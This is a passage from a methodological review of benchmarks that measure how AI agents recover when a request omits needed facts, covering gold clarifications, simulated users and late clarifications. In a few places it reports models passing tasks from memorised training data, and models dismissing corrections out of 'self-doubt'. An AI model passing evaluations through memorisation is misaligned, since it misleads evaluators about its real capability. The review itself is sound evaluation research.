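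Tasks that meet these criteria then have to pass two tests with real models. The necessity test requires that reference models succeed at most 5% of the time when they can't ask for help, which rules out tasks whose gaps models can get around. The sufficiency test requires that at least one model succeed nearly 90% of the time when it has all the answers, which rules out tasks that are too hard or that remain broken once the gaps are filled. Because only one model has to pass the sufficiency test, the gaps may not be the main obstacle for the others, so each tested model still needs its own run with all the answers provided.

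Annotators could change the code, database and documentation as well as the request, which let them remove copies of the answer from places where an agent would look. Elfeki and colleagues also squashed the history of code changes into a single entry so agents could not find answers there. For database tasks, they made sure the correct query returned results, because otherwise any wrong query that returned nothing would have counted as correct. Each task went through five or six rounds of human review.

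Many of the gaps can't be seen from the request alone. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A reviewer who reads only the request would probably miss many of these gaps too, so checking this kind of task means working through it.

These strict filters have drawbacks. Every task has several blockers, and an agent has to resolve all of them to pass, so one that gets three answers out of four scores the same as one that gets none. The bare score is also close to zero by design, which leaves plenty of room for clarification to help. But that makes it a poor measure of how much people lose through ordinary vagueness, because many real omissions are the kind the fourth criterion excludes, where a sensible default would have been fine.

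### Facts the model can find or guess

Cuts probably fail most often because the model can work out the missing fact. LHAW's example of a missing goal has this weakness. The original request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and to save them in a payroll workbook with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The cut version omits the calculation but keeps both files, the workbook's name and the column headings. A good agent is supposed to ask what calculation to perform, but most people could tell from the headings.

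When a model can recover the missing information without asking, the bare score is close to the full score and a gold clarification adds little. In the transcripts, the model finds the fact in a file or makes an assumption that turns out to be right. Some kinds of information seem easier to recover than others. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 had a pass@3 of 92% on requests that lacked context and 37% on those that lacked a constraint, although only twelve requests lacked context.

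LHAW removes information only from the request, so an agent may still find it elsewhere in its environment. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes six variants of each task with information removed, and also checked what the tools' names, descriptions and outputs still revealed.

Other facts can't be found in the agent's surroundings, but the model supplies them anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often this happens. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they checked whether the output also met the other ten. They counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it when the prompt left it out.

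By this standard, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. They guessed 70.7% of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. The models may not always be guessing, since one that starts every answer with a summary meets that requirement by default. Either way, removing a formatting instruction from a benchmark request will often make no difference, while removing a rule for an unusual case is more likely to create a real gap.

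The guesses were also unstable. A model's success at meeting a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim if the prompt didn't ask for it. An evaluator therefore has to rerun the bare condition for every model and version to measure how guessable a fact is. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models guessed more, so many cuts that hurt the models of 2025 may not hurt current ones.

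When a missing fact has only a few possible values, a model can often guess it correctly. Pass@3 then hides most of the drop in score caused by removing the fact, because only one of three runs has to succeed. Removing facts with many possible values avoids this problem, as does scoring single runs.

### Facts the model remembers

A model may also have seen the original task, or its solution, during training. In the transcript, the model then uses a detail that appears in neither the request nor the files. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django, the web framework, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI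 also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory.

Ambig-SWE takes all its tasks from this benchmark. In its Hidden setting, Qwen 3 Coder had to fix the handling of two-digit years. It cited internet and operating-system standards from memory, assumed that the existing cut-off year was wrong, and wrote a correct fix without exploring much of the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that such assumptions may inflate its score. Qwen may have remembered the task or simply known the standards well. Only knowledge of the standards would help with a new request.

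Memory mostly raises the bare score, because in the full condition the model has the fact anyway, so the loss looks too small. Evaluators can test for this by giving the model the cut request without files or tools and asking for the missing value. If it can name an arbitrary value, such as an exact colour code, it has probably seen the task. Evaluators can also change the value before removing it, for example by replacing #87CEEB with another code in the original request and the checks. A model that remembers the old value will then get the task wrong. Elfeki and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because models had memorised so much of it, and they keep 100 of their 300 tasks private.

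### Complete requests and unfair marking

When cutting a detail from a request leaves a different valid task, the problem is harder to spot from the scores, because the model fails without the clarification and succeeds with it, as it would on a very good test item. In the example of the users aged 18 to 34, telling the model the age range would recover the whole loss. But the cut request was already complete, so the model had no reason to ask about age. If a test condition let it choose whether to ask, it would wrongly appear reluctant to. The warning sign is that the runs agree with each other on an answer that fits the request as written.

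LHAW's judge looks for this kind of agreement, but it will miss some cases because it requires all runs to reach the same answer. A request such as "write a summary" has many good answers, and one careless run would also break the agreement. As a further check, people who have not seen the original could read the cut request and say whether they would need to ask anything before starting.

The checks can also reject a reasonable solution. This is fair if the clarification would have prevented the mistake, for example when the user wanted sky blue and the model guessed grey. It is unfair when neither the full request nor the clarification settles the point. The model then keeps failing in the full and gold conditions, and different runs fail with different but defensible solutions.

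OpenAI found many such cases when it audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the request. The audit covered tasks that were hard for the model, so the rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower.

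OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also broken. This affects LHAW and HiL-Bench, which both draw on that benchmark, although their filters should remove many of the worst tasks. If several models can pass the tests when given the complete request, the tests are probably not impossibly strict. The filters are less helpful against tests that are too lax, which OpenAI also found. A lax test may pass a repair that ignores the missing detail, making the removal of that detail look harmless when it wasn't. Requiring models to solve the original task can even favour memorised tasks, because a model that remembers the expected function name will pass a test that would reject a new solution using a different name.

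### Synthetic and naturally vague requests

Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by collecting requests that people left vague. Human annotators marked many SWE-bench issues as underspecified when they selected the Verified set. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared these issues with the summaries that GPT-4o wrote for Ambig-SWE, looking for descriptions that fit one set of texts better than the other. The natural issues contained more code, error messages, file references, links and unfinished sentences, and more information about reproducing the problem. The researchers found no features that were more common in the summaries.

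The summaries in Ambig-SWE are vaguer than most naturally vague issues because the prompt asked GPT-4o to make them too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue. On average, they kept 18% of the words in the original issues and 8.5% of the names and other specific terms. A few natural issues are just as vague, such as one that only asks for a way to print singularity functions in plain text. But a typical natural issue gives an agent more information, so Ambig-SWE probably overstates how much agents' performance drops when people write vague issues.

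Vijayvargiya and colleagues nevertheless chose synthetic requests, because the natural ones have no verified complete version. Without one, an evaluator can't run the full condition, write a gold clarification, or tell whether a better score came from filling the gap or from something else. A complete request reconstructed from the repair that the developers eventually accepted might require details that the original user didn't care about, because that repair is only one way of solving the problem.

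Synthetic requests also omit different facts than natural ones do. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them or what they haven't thought about. LHAW's priority score favours removing facts that are both essential and hard to guess, which a sensible user would try to include. The loss on such requests is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in everyday use. The share of the loss that a clarification recovers is less affected, because the bare and full conditions use the same tasks, but it could also change with the kind of fact removed.

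Synthetic requests are better for comparing how well models use clarifications, because each has a known answer and a matched complete version. Estimating what users lose requires natural requests, ideally with their writers available to say what they meant. A small set of natural requests could also show which facts people usually omit, so an evaluator could remove the same kinds of facts in similar proportions from a larger set of complete tasks.

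## Supplying the answer: prepared clarifications and simulated users

When a request lacks needed information, the experiment must supply it through either a gold clarification or a simulated user's replies to the model's questions. In either case, an answer that gives too little or too much information changes the score, and that change is easy to mistake for a strength or weakness of the model.

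### Writing and checking a gold clarification

Cutting a request usually leaves a record of the information needed to clarify it. For each cut request, Pu and colleagues store the original request and the removed values, such as "#87CEEB". A colour code alone would be a poor clarification because it doesn't show where the colour belongs. If the spreadsheet request has lost both formatting details, a usable clarification is "The top-header cells should be sky blue (#87CEEB), and all cell values should be horizontally centred." This states which cells each detail applies to and stays close to the original wording, so the gold and full conditions differ mainly in when the model receives the details.

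The answer also has to be exact. In HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues accepted "Use |via| with no spaces" as an answer but not "Use an appropriate separator".

An evaluator can check a clarification by having someone who hasn't seen the original request rebuild it from the cut request and the clarification, adding nothing of their own. The evaluator then compares the content of the rebuilt request with the original. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote a prompt that could be used for half of this comparison. It has a language model list every fact that appears in a full software issue but not in its summary, ignoring differences of style. A lost error message counts as missing, but a less detailed explanation of the same bug doesn't. Given the rebuilt request instead of the summary, the model would list what the clarification failed to restore. Swapping the two texts would produce a list of what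 the clarification added, and both lists should be empty. A language model can also do the rebuilding, but it may hide a fault in the clarification by filling the gap with a sensible guess, so it's worth having a person read a sample.

The joined-message control is another check. If models solve the original task but fail the joined version, the clarification has probably left something out. HiL-Bench's full-information condition is a similar check, which gives the model the altered task along with all the prepared answers. The four models that Elfeki and colleagues tested in detail, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved 86–91% of the database tasks at least once in three runs, so most of those answers must be sufficient. On the software tasks, the range was 67–85%. Some of the remaining failures may come from incomplete answers and others from difficult repairs, but the scores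 don't show which.

### Answers that say too little or too much

If the clarification for the header colour is just "blue", the model still has to guess the shade and will usually fail. The gold score then stays near the bare score, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model can't use information that arrives late.

Suppose instead that the clarification gives the colour code and adds that the headers take up the first two rows. The full request doesn't mention rows, so a model has less to work out in the gold condition than in the full condition. The file locations known to Ambig-SWE's simulated user are extra information of this kind. Extra help is easy to see when it pushes the gold score above the full score, but harder to notice when it cancels out a real loss. For example, suppose a model scores 30% in the bare condition and 70% in the full condition, and would score 55%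 with an exact clarification, recovering 62.5% of the loss. If extra details add another 15 points, its gold score is 70% and it appears to recover the whole loss.

In the worst case the answer contains the solution, for example a script that formats the sheet. The gold score would then mostly measure whether the model can run a script. This is a particular risk in software repair, because a bug report or the developers' discussion of it may contain the fix, and Ambig-SWE's simulated user has access to both the report and the discussion. When a Deepseek model asked it how a certain Python class worked, the user replied that the class relies on `inspect.isfunction`, "which fails for properties". This reply identifies the faulty check behind the bug, but an answer is a leak only when it goes beyond the full request. If the full issue also identifies the check, the reply isn't a leak, since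 an agent in the full condition would have the same help.

### How the clarification reaches the model

The evaluator also has to decide who appears to have raised the missing point. The transcript can show the model asking about it in its own words and the user answering, the user adding the detail as an afterthought, or a plain message that gives the facts without explanation.

Zhang and Choi used a question and answer that another model had written. This form most resembles the conditions in which the tested model asks its own question, so it suits a comparison with them. However, it attributes to the tested model a question it never asked. A model that sees a well-aimed question in its own earlier turn may continue as if it had noticed the gap, and work more carefully than it otherwise would. Agents in LHAW and HiL-Bench ask questions through a tool, so to create a matching gold condition,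 the evaluator must also fabricate a tool call that returns the clarification. A model may treat a tool's output differently from a user's message.

Writing the clarification as an afterthought avoids having to invent a question for it to answer, and people do send such messages. But a phrase like "sorry, I forgot to say" also signals that the earlier request was faulty, which might lead the model to start again when it would otherwise have revised its first attempt. A plain message that only states the facts has fewer such cues, but it reads oddly in a conversation, and it may be unclear whether it adds to the earlier instructions or replaces them.

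A short afterthought seems the best default for the gold condition, where the model hasn't asked anything. The question form is better for subtracting the required-asking score from the gold score. Running a sample of requests in both forms would show how much the choice matters.

### Three rules for answering questions

When the model asks its own questions, what it learns depends on how the simulated user is instructed to reply. Ambig-SWE's prompt tells the simulated user to give any information in the issue that is directly relevant to the question, and to reply "I don't have that information" if the question is unrelated or the user is unsure.

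LHAW's simulated user, GPT-4.1 by default, is given the original request, the cut version and a list of the removed values. Pu and colleagues say it answers only questions about what was removed and leaves the rest to the agent's best judgment, but the prompts they print don't quite match this. The general prompt tells the simulated user to find the exact values missing from the cut request and provide them. It has no instruction about other questions, although it leaves space for additional text. The MCP-Atlas prompt tells the simulated user to answer other questions by saying that it isn't sure or can't remember. An agent might react differently to these replies, because "use your best judgment" permits a guess, while "I can't remember" implies that there is a right answer. Anyone who reports results from a simulated user should therefore publish its exact prompt.

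HiL-Bench's simulated user gives only prepared answers. Llama 3.3 70B compares each of the agent's questions with a register of the task's gaps, which holds a description, some sample questions and a fixed answer for each gap. If the question targets a gap, the agent gets the fixed answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". A question too broad to identify a particular gap counts as irrelevant, and a question about several gaps gets the answer to only one.

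Suppose the spreadsheet request has lost both the colour and the centring, and a model asks a single question. The replies below follow from the rules, although a language model playing the user might not always keep to them.

| Question | Ambig-SWE's rule | LHAW's rule | HiL-Bench's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you tell me more about the formatting?" | Probably the colour and the centring | Probably the colour and the centring | "irrelevant question" |
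| "What colour should the headers be, how should I align the values, and which font should I use?" | The colour and the centring, but no information about the font | The colour and the centring, with the font left to the model | Either the colour or the centring |

Across 100 such requests, a model that always succeeds with both details and never without them might ask the vague question on 30, the compound question on 40, and two separate, precise questions on the other 30. It would recover the whole loss under the rules of Ambig-SWE and LHAW, but only 30% of it under HiL-Bench's rule, unless it asked again.

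The strict rule stops a model from getting all the answers, without noticing a single gap, by asking "Is there anything else I should know?" every time. But the treatment of compound questions is hard to defend as realistic, because a helpful colleague would answer every part they could. Elfeki and colleagues limit the reply to one gap so that each gap needs its own question.

This choice probably affects some models more than others. In LHAW, a language-model judge found poorly formed questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included any questions, compared with 45% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault was combining several questions in one. In HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per database task, on tasks with about four gaps each, so it could have filled fewer than half of the gaps on average, however broad its questions were.

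HiL-Bench's matching also makes mistakes. Elfeki and colleagues compared it with human annotators' decisions and found a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%. Nearly every question it accepted was valid, but it rejected about one valid question in eleven. A task has 3.8 gaps on average, and the agent has to fill them all. If the errors are independent, an agent that asks one valid question about each gap will get every answer on only about 70% of tasks (0.91 to the power of 3.8). The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" wrongly implies that the detail doesn't matter.

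As a compromise, the simulated user could answer every part of a compound question that targets a gap, and reply to a vague question with "What do you need to know?" Its answers could be sentences copied from the gold clarification. A model that asks the right questions would then receive the same information as in the gold condition, and the simulated user's phrasing would no longer affect the difference between the two scores.

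### Simulated users compared with people

Simulated users with the same information can produce different results. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play five kinds of user, all of whom knew what they wanted. Agents could ask these users about faulty requests involving operating systems, databases and online services. Averaged over seven models, the success rate ranged from 57% with an "avoidant" user, who was reluctant to give details, to 70% with a "spontaneous" one, who made quick decisions.

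The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Qwen3 by 6 points with a "dependent" user, who kept deferring to the agent, and trailed it by 13 with an "intuitive" user, who answered vaguely. A simulated user's manner can therefore affect both how much models recover and which one appears to recover better. Bao and colleagues took the five characters from a psychological framework of decision-making styles, so their results don't show how common each kind of user is in practice.

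An agent's score also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the user model. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They note that Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, which could inflate the agent's score.

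*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) observed that few studies had directly compared the behaviour of simulated and real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a large comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, with three conversations for each of its 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

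Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who volunteer information, stay polite and rarely push back when the agent makes a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, gave nearly twice as many details such as order numbers per message as people did. Agents still succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, so extra detail doesn't always help the agent. Zhou and colleagues think UserLM-8b and similar models followed their role instructions poorly.

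More capable models were not reliably more lifelike as simulated users. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

Evaluators can't simply subtract the 14-point difference between people and the most favourable simulated user from a recovery score. A customer in τ-bench chooses how much to reveal in the first message. In a recovery experiment, the evaluator has already fixed the cut request, so the simulated user can reveal too much only in its replies. This would raise the scores in the asking conditions without changing the bare and full scores, making recovery look larger than it is.

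Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. The average success rate on these tasks with a simulated user was 50%, because Seshadri and colleagues had picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels. The differences were larger at some of these levels. Tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation had a success rate of only 39.0% with people, while tasks with no successes in five simulated runs had a success rate of 30.8% with people. Some of this second difference is probably due to chance, since five runs of a task can all fail without the task being impossible.

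Results also varied between groups of people. Among the Americans, GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluation with one simulated user would not show this difference.

### What real users can answer

People make mistakes even when they have the answers in front of them. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user. They judged the user solely responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulated user. They attribute the difference to people's ambiguous messages, misunderstandings and failure to follow the instructions fully. An agent that recovers well with a simulated user may therefore recover less well with a person, whose clarification is more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

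The participants in both studies were acting out written instructions, whereas someone with a request of their own may not know the answer. A manager who wants "the usual blue" probably can't supply #87CEEB, but could point to last year's report. Whether a user can answer also depends on what the model asks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the simulated user didn't have, while the Claude models asked more about how the software behaved and failed. The simulated user had only the information in its files, so this is indirect evidence about people. A more direct test would show models' questions to the people who wrote naturally vague requests, and record how often they answer correctly, answer wrongly or don't know. An evaluator could then give the simulated user similar limits.

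### When a simulated user is good enough

*SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluations. The case is strongest when the aim is to compare how models use information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues explain that their simulated user was meant to give the agent missing details, not to imitate real users. A patient, well-informed user suits this purpose because a low score is then less likely to be caused by the user. The evaluator can also control exactly what the simulated user knows, which is impossible with people.

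Simulated users also make it easier to repeat an experiment when a new model comes out, if the model playing the user is still available. Seshadri and colleagues considered Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their study, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. Elfeki and colleagues avoided this risk by using a fixed version of an open-weight model. Its answers are also fixed, whereas LHAW runs GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, so the wording of its replies varies from run to run.

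Despite these advantages, an agent's results with simulated users may not predict how well it will do with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on a broad set of tasks with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report any change in the agents' ranking or the main conclusion. A recovery experiment needs this human check only for the conditions in which the model asks questions, since the bare, gold and full conditions can run without a simulated user.

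## Testing when the clarification arrives

A prepared clarification can reach an agent at any point in its work. If the message about sky-blue headers comes before the agent has opened the workbook, it works almost like a complete request. If it comes after the agent has saved a grey version, the agent has to detect that the file is wrong and redo part of it. A gold condition that always delivers the answer at the same moment measures recovery only for that timing.

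Gulati and colleagues varied when the clarification arrived. They gave 84 of LHAW's cut requests (36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro) to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 as a fourth model on MCP-Atlas. Each model tried each request three times in each of seven conditions: full, bare, and five in which the missing information arrived 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through. That made 6,048 runs.

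### Finding the insertion step

Nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends, so the percentages need a yardstick. Gulati and colleagues first ran each model three times on the complete request and took the average number of actions, rounded to a whole number, as the length *B*. An action is one tool call or one message. For a timing *t*, the clarification arrives after action number

max(1, ⌊*B* · *t*⌋),

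where the brackets mean rounding down. If *B* is 20, the five insertion points are actions 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. If *B* is 6, they are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, so the 10% and 30% conditions are the same. A few SWE-Bench Pro tasks had a *B* of 1, which makes all five conditions the same and flattens that benchmark's results.

On MCP-Atlas, *B* ranged from 6 to 20. For every run shorter than 20 actions, the 10% point therefore falls after the first action, and the 30% point comes at most four actions later.

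The clarifications came from templates, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Some were poor. One request had lost both a date and a selection rule, and the second half of its clarification was "Also, 0.50", with no indication of what the number applied to. Faults like this lower the score at all five points, so they distort the comparison with the full condition more than the comparison between early and late clarification.

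An agent given an incomplete request may also take more or fewer actions than one given the complete request. In one MCP-Atlas example, the user wanted CSV, but the models defaulted to JSON and had all finished the task before the clarification arrived at the 90% point.

### A bound on the value of a late answer

Gulati and colleagues based their predictions on a simple model. Let VOI(*t*) be the gain over the bare condition from a clarification at time *t*, and let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Then

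VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*)).

If three quarters of the actions depend on a wrong guess, the clarification is worth at most a quarter of what it would have been worth at the start. Gulati and colleagues expected *C* to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because the choice of goal affects every later step. They expected it to rise more slowly when an input is missing, because that affects only the steps that use the input. Learning about a constraint late might even do harm, since the agent may already have violated it and could make further mistakes while trying to fix the violation.

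The bound assumes that an agent can't undo committed actions, but an agent that has coloured some cells grey can recolour them. Also, *C* is defined so that it immediately reaches 1 if the first action in a run depends on the missing fact. The bound then implies that the clarification is worthless, although the agent has lost only one action. Measuring *C* as a share of the work in the whole run would avoid this problem.

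Gulati and colleagues did not measure *C* directly, so their results can't confirm the bound. If the bound holds, the results only limit how large *C* could have been. For missing goals on MCP-Atlas, a complete request was worth 0.40 and a clarification at 30% was worth 0.10, which would put *C* at no more than 75% by then.

### How recovery changed with delay

These are the pass@3 scores for the three most common kinds of missing information, except missing constraints on TheAgentCompany, where every score was zero. A combination is one request paired with one model.

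| Condition | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | MCP-Atlas, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | TheAgentCompany, goal | TheAgentCompany, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Clarification at 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Clarification at 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
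| Clarification at 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Clarification at 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Clarification at 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Bare | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Number of combinations | 18 | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 31 | 65 | 50 |

The benefit of clarification fell most sharply with delay for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. The earliest clarification recovered 95% of the loss, but clarification at 30% recovered only a quarter, at 50% a tenth, and after that nothing. For missing inputs, the earliest clarification recovered just over half of the loss. Clarification at 30% or 50% recovered about an eighth, and at 70% it recovered nothing. At 90%, the agents scored lower than they had with no clarification.

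In Gulati and colleagues' table, clarifying the inputs at 30% or 50% recovers about an eighth of the gap, although they write that clarification up to the 50% point recovers most of it. Even that eighth may only reflect which combinations were counted. With three runs per combination, pass@3 is either 0 or 1, so the averages can be converted back into counts. A score of 0.36 is 10 successes out of 28. The bare score of 0.33 fits 10 out of 30, because the bare and full conditions could include a few combinations that the others lacked. If the two extra combinations both failed, the clarification recovered nothing.

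The abstract also claims that any type of clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since a goal clarification at 90% still recovered about two thirds of the loss and a constraint clarification about half. Across all three benchmarks and four kinds of information, the paper has 22 averages for clarifications at 70% or 90%. Twelve are above the bare score, four equal it and six are below, mostly by a few points. The main text is more careful and notes that scores with late constraint clarifications on SWE-Bench Pro stayed above the bare score.

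Goal clarifications also lost most of their value after 10% only on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal clarification at 30% recovered nearly everything. Gulati and colleagues suggest that delay hurts more on MCP-Atlas because its tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, so a wrong choice of tools at the start uses up much of the run.

### Small cells and low scores

Even the steepest fall in the table is based on few cases. Between 10% and 30%, the goal score on MCP-Atlas fell from 14 successes to 9 out of 18 combinations. If no combination changed in the other direction, a sign test on those five changes gives a *p*-value of 0.06. The combinations also aren't independent, since up to four of them share a request. In a larger test, gains over the bare condition were still significant at the 30% point for missing goals and constraints, but only among requests that LHAW had classed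 as outcome-critical.

The counts for the other two benchmarks exceed the number of possible combinations of request and model. On TheAgentCompany, 30 requests and three models allow 90 combinations, but the paper reports 130, including 15 for missing constraints. On SWE-Bench Pro, 54 are possible, but the paper reports 88, including 12 for missing context. Some combinations must appear more than once, so these cells contain less evidence than their sizes suggest.

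On TheAgentCompany, most tasks fail even with a complete request, so the differences of two to four points between insertion times are weak evidence about the effect of timing.

The MCP-Atlas constraint tasks have the same problem. Agents solved 12% of them with or without the constraint, so there was no loss from which to compute a recovered share. Yet Pu and colleagues reported an average pass@3 of 96% on complete MCP-Atlas requests. Something other than missing information seems to have lowered scores in the timing experiment, possibly because Gulati and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero. At that setting, three runs tend to be nearly identical, so pass@3 loses most of its advantage over a single try.

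### Whether timing affects all models alike

Because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same requests, Gulati and colleagues conclude that the effect of timing depends mainly on the task. On TheAgentCompany, the rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the correlation would be this high if the same tasks were impossible for all the models, even if timing made no difference. The correlation was highest on the benchmark where timing had no clear effect. Subtracting each task's average score before comparing models would give a better test.

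A second experiment suggests that models differ in how the timing of a clarification affects them. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete versions of 165 tasks on test websites. They recorded a run of each task without the missing detail, replayed it up to 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its length, and then supplied the detail. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the tasks without the detail, 47% when it arrived at 20%, and 57% when it arrived at 80%. Over the same range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. All six models did better with the detail than without it at every point tested. Zou and colleagues attribute the rise for Opus to its ability to reuse earlier progress and fix only what had changed.

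They also report a steep fall for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 44% to 24%, but those figures are probably a copying error. From the 40% point on, the figures for Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1 are identical on every website. With the detail inserted at 60%, Haiku solved about 38% of the tasks in the main experiment and DeepSeek about 30%, but the timing table gives 28% for both, so the repeated figures more likely belong to DeepSeek. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 also have identical results at 80%. The rise for Opus doesn't depend on any of these rows.

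### Why early assumptions persist

One of Zou and colleagues' examples shows how an agent can read a clarification and still fail. The user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds while the agent is working that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent has already entered another starting point in the map and requested a route. In the failed run, it acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in place and reports the times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and recalculates.

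In software work, an assumption can also persist outside the conversation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code can still follow the earlier reading after a correction appears in the conversation.

Laban and colleagues looked for the same kind of commitment in their sharded conversations. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, models scored an average of 30.9% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and conversations that invite an early answer may differ in other ways. Old assumptions also seem to remain in correct programs, which were 27% longer when they came from sharded conversations than when they came from complete instructions.

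Deleting the model's earlier replies is a more direct test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) did this in split arithmetic conversations and recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the original failures, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through to the final answer.

Models may also fail because they don't accept the new information. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, changed details in maths and programming problems, then inserted the correction 10 to 90% of the way through a model's reasoning. Accuracy generally fell as the correction came later. They attributed about 80% of the errors at the 30% point to "self-doubt", in which the model questions the correction and continues with the original problem. On two easier sets of maths problems, accuracy no longer dropped when they added a sentence,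 written as if by the model, saying that it had verified the correction. These corrections contradicted the original request, so a clarification that only adds missing information may cause less doubt.

### Counting wasted actions

A later clarification can also make an agent waste more work without changing whether it succeeds. Gulati and colleagues counted an action before the clarification as wasted if its effects didn't appear in the run with the complete request. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share rose from none when the clarification came at the 10% point to 21.7% at the 90% point. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. For SWE-Bench Pro, they report the number of wasted actions, which rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

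They treat these figures as upper limits, because some of the work counted as wasted is useful. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may list all the tables and find it. Ordinary variation between runs also inflates the figures. On MCP-Atlas, usually only one action comes before the 10% point, so 38.4% means the first action was often one that the fully informed agent didn't take. Two runs with the complete request might also begin differently, and comparing them would show how much apparent waste occurs when the request is missing nothing.

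### Noticing the gap

Like any gold condition, the experiment doesn't test whether the agent would have noticed that information was missing. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to treat their scores as upper bounds on the value of information. Their agents also couldn't ask questions in the timed conditions, which may have changed how the agents planned.

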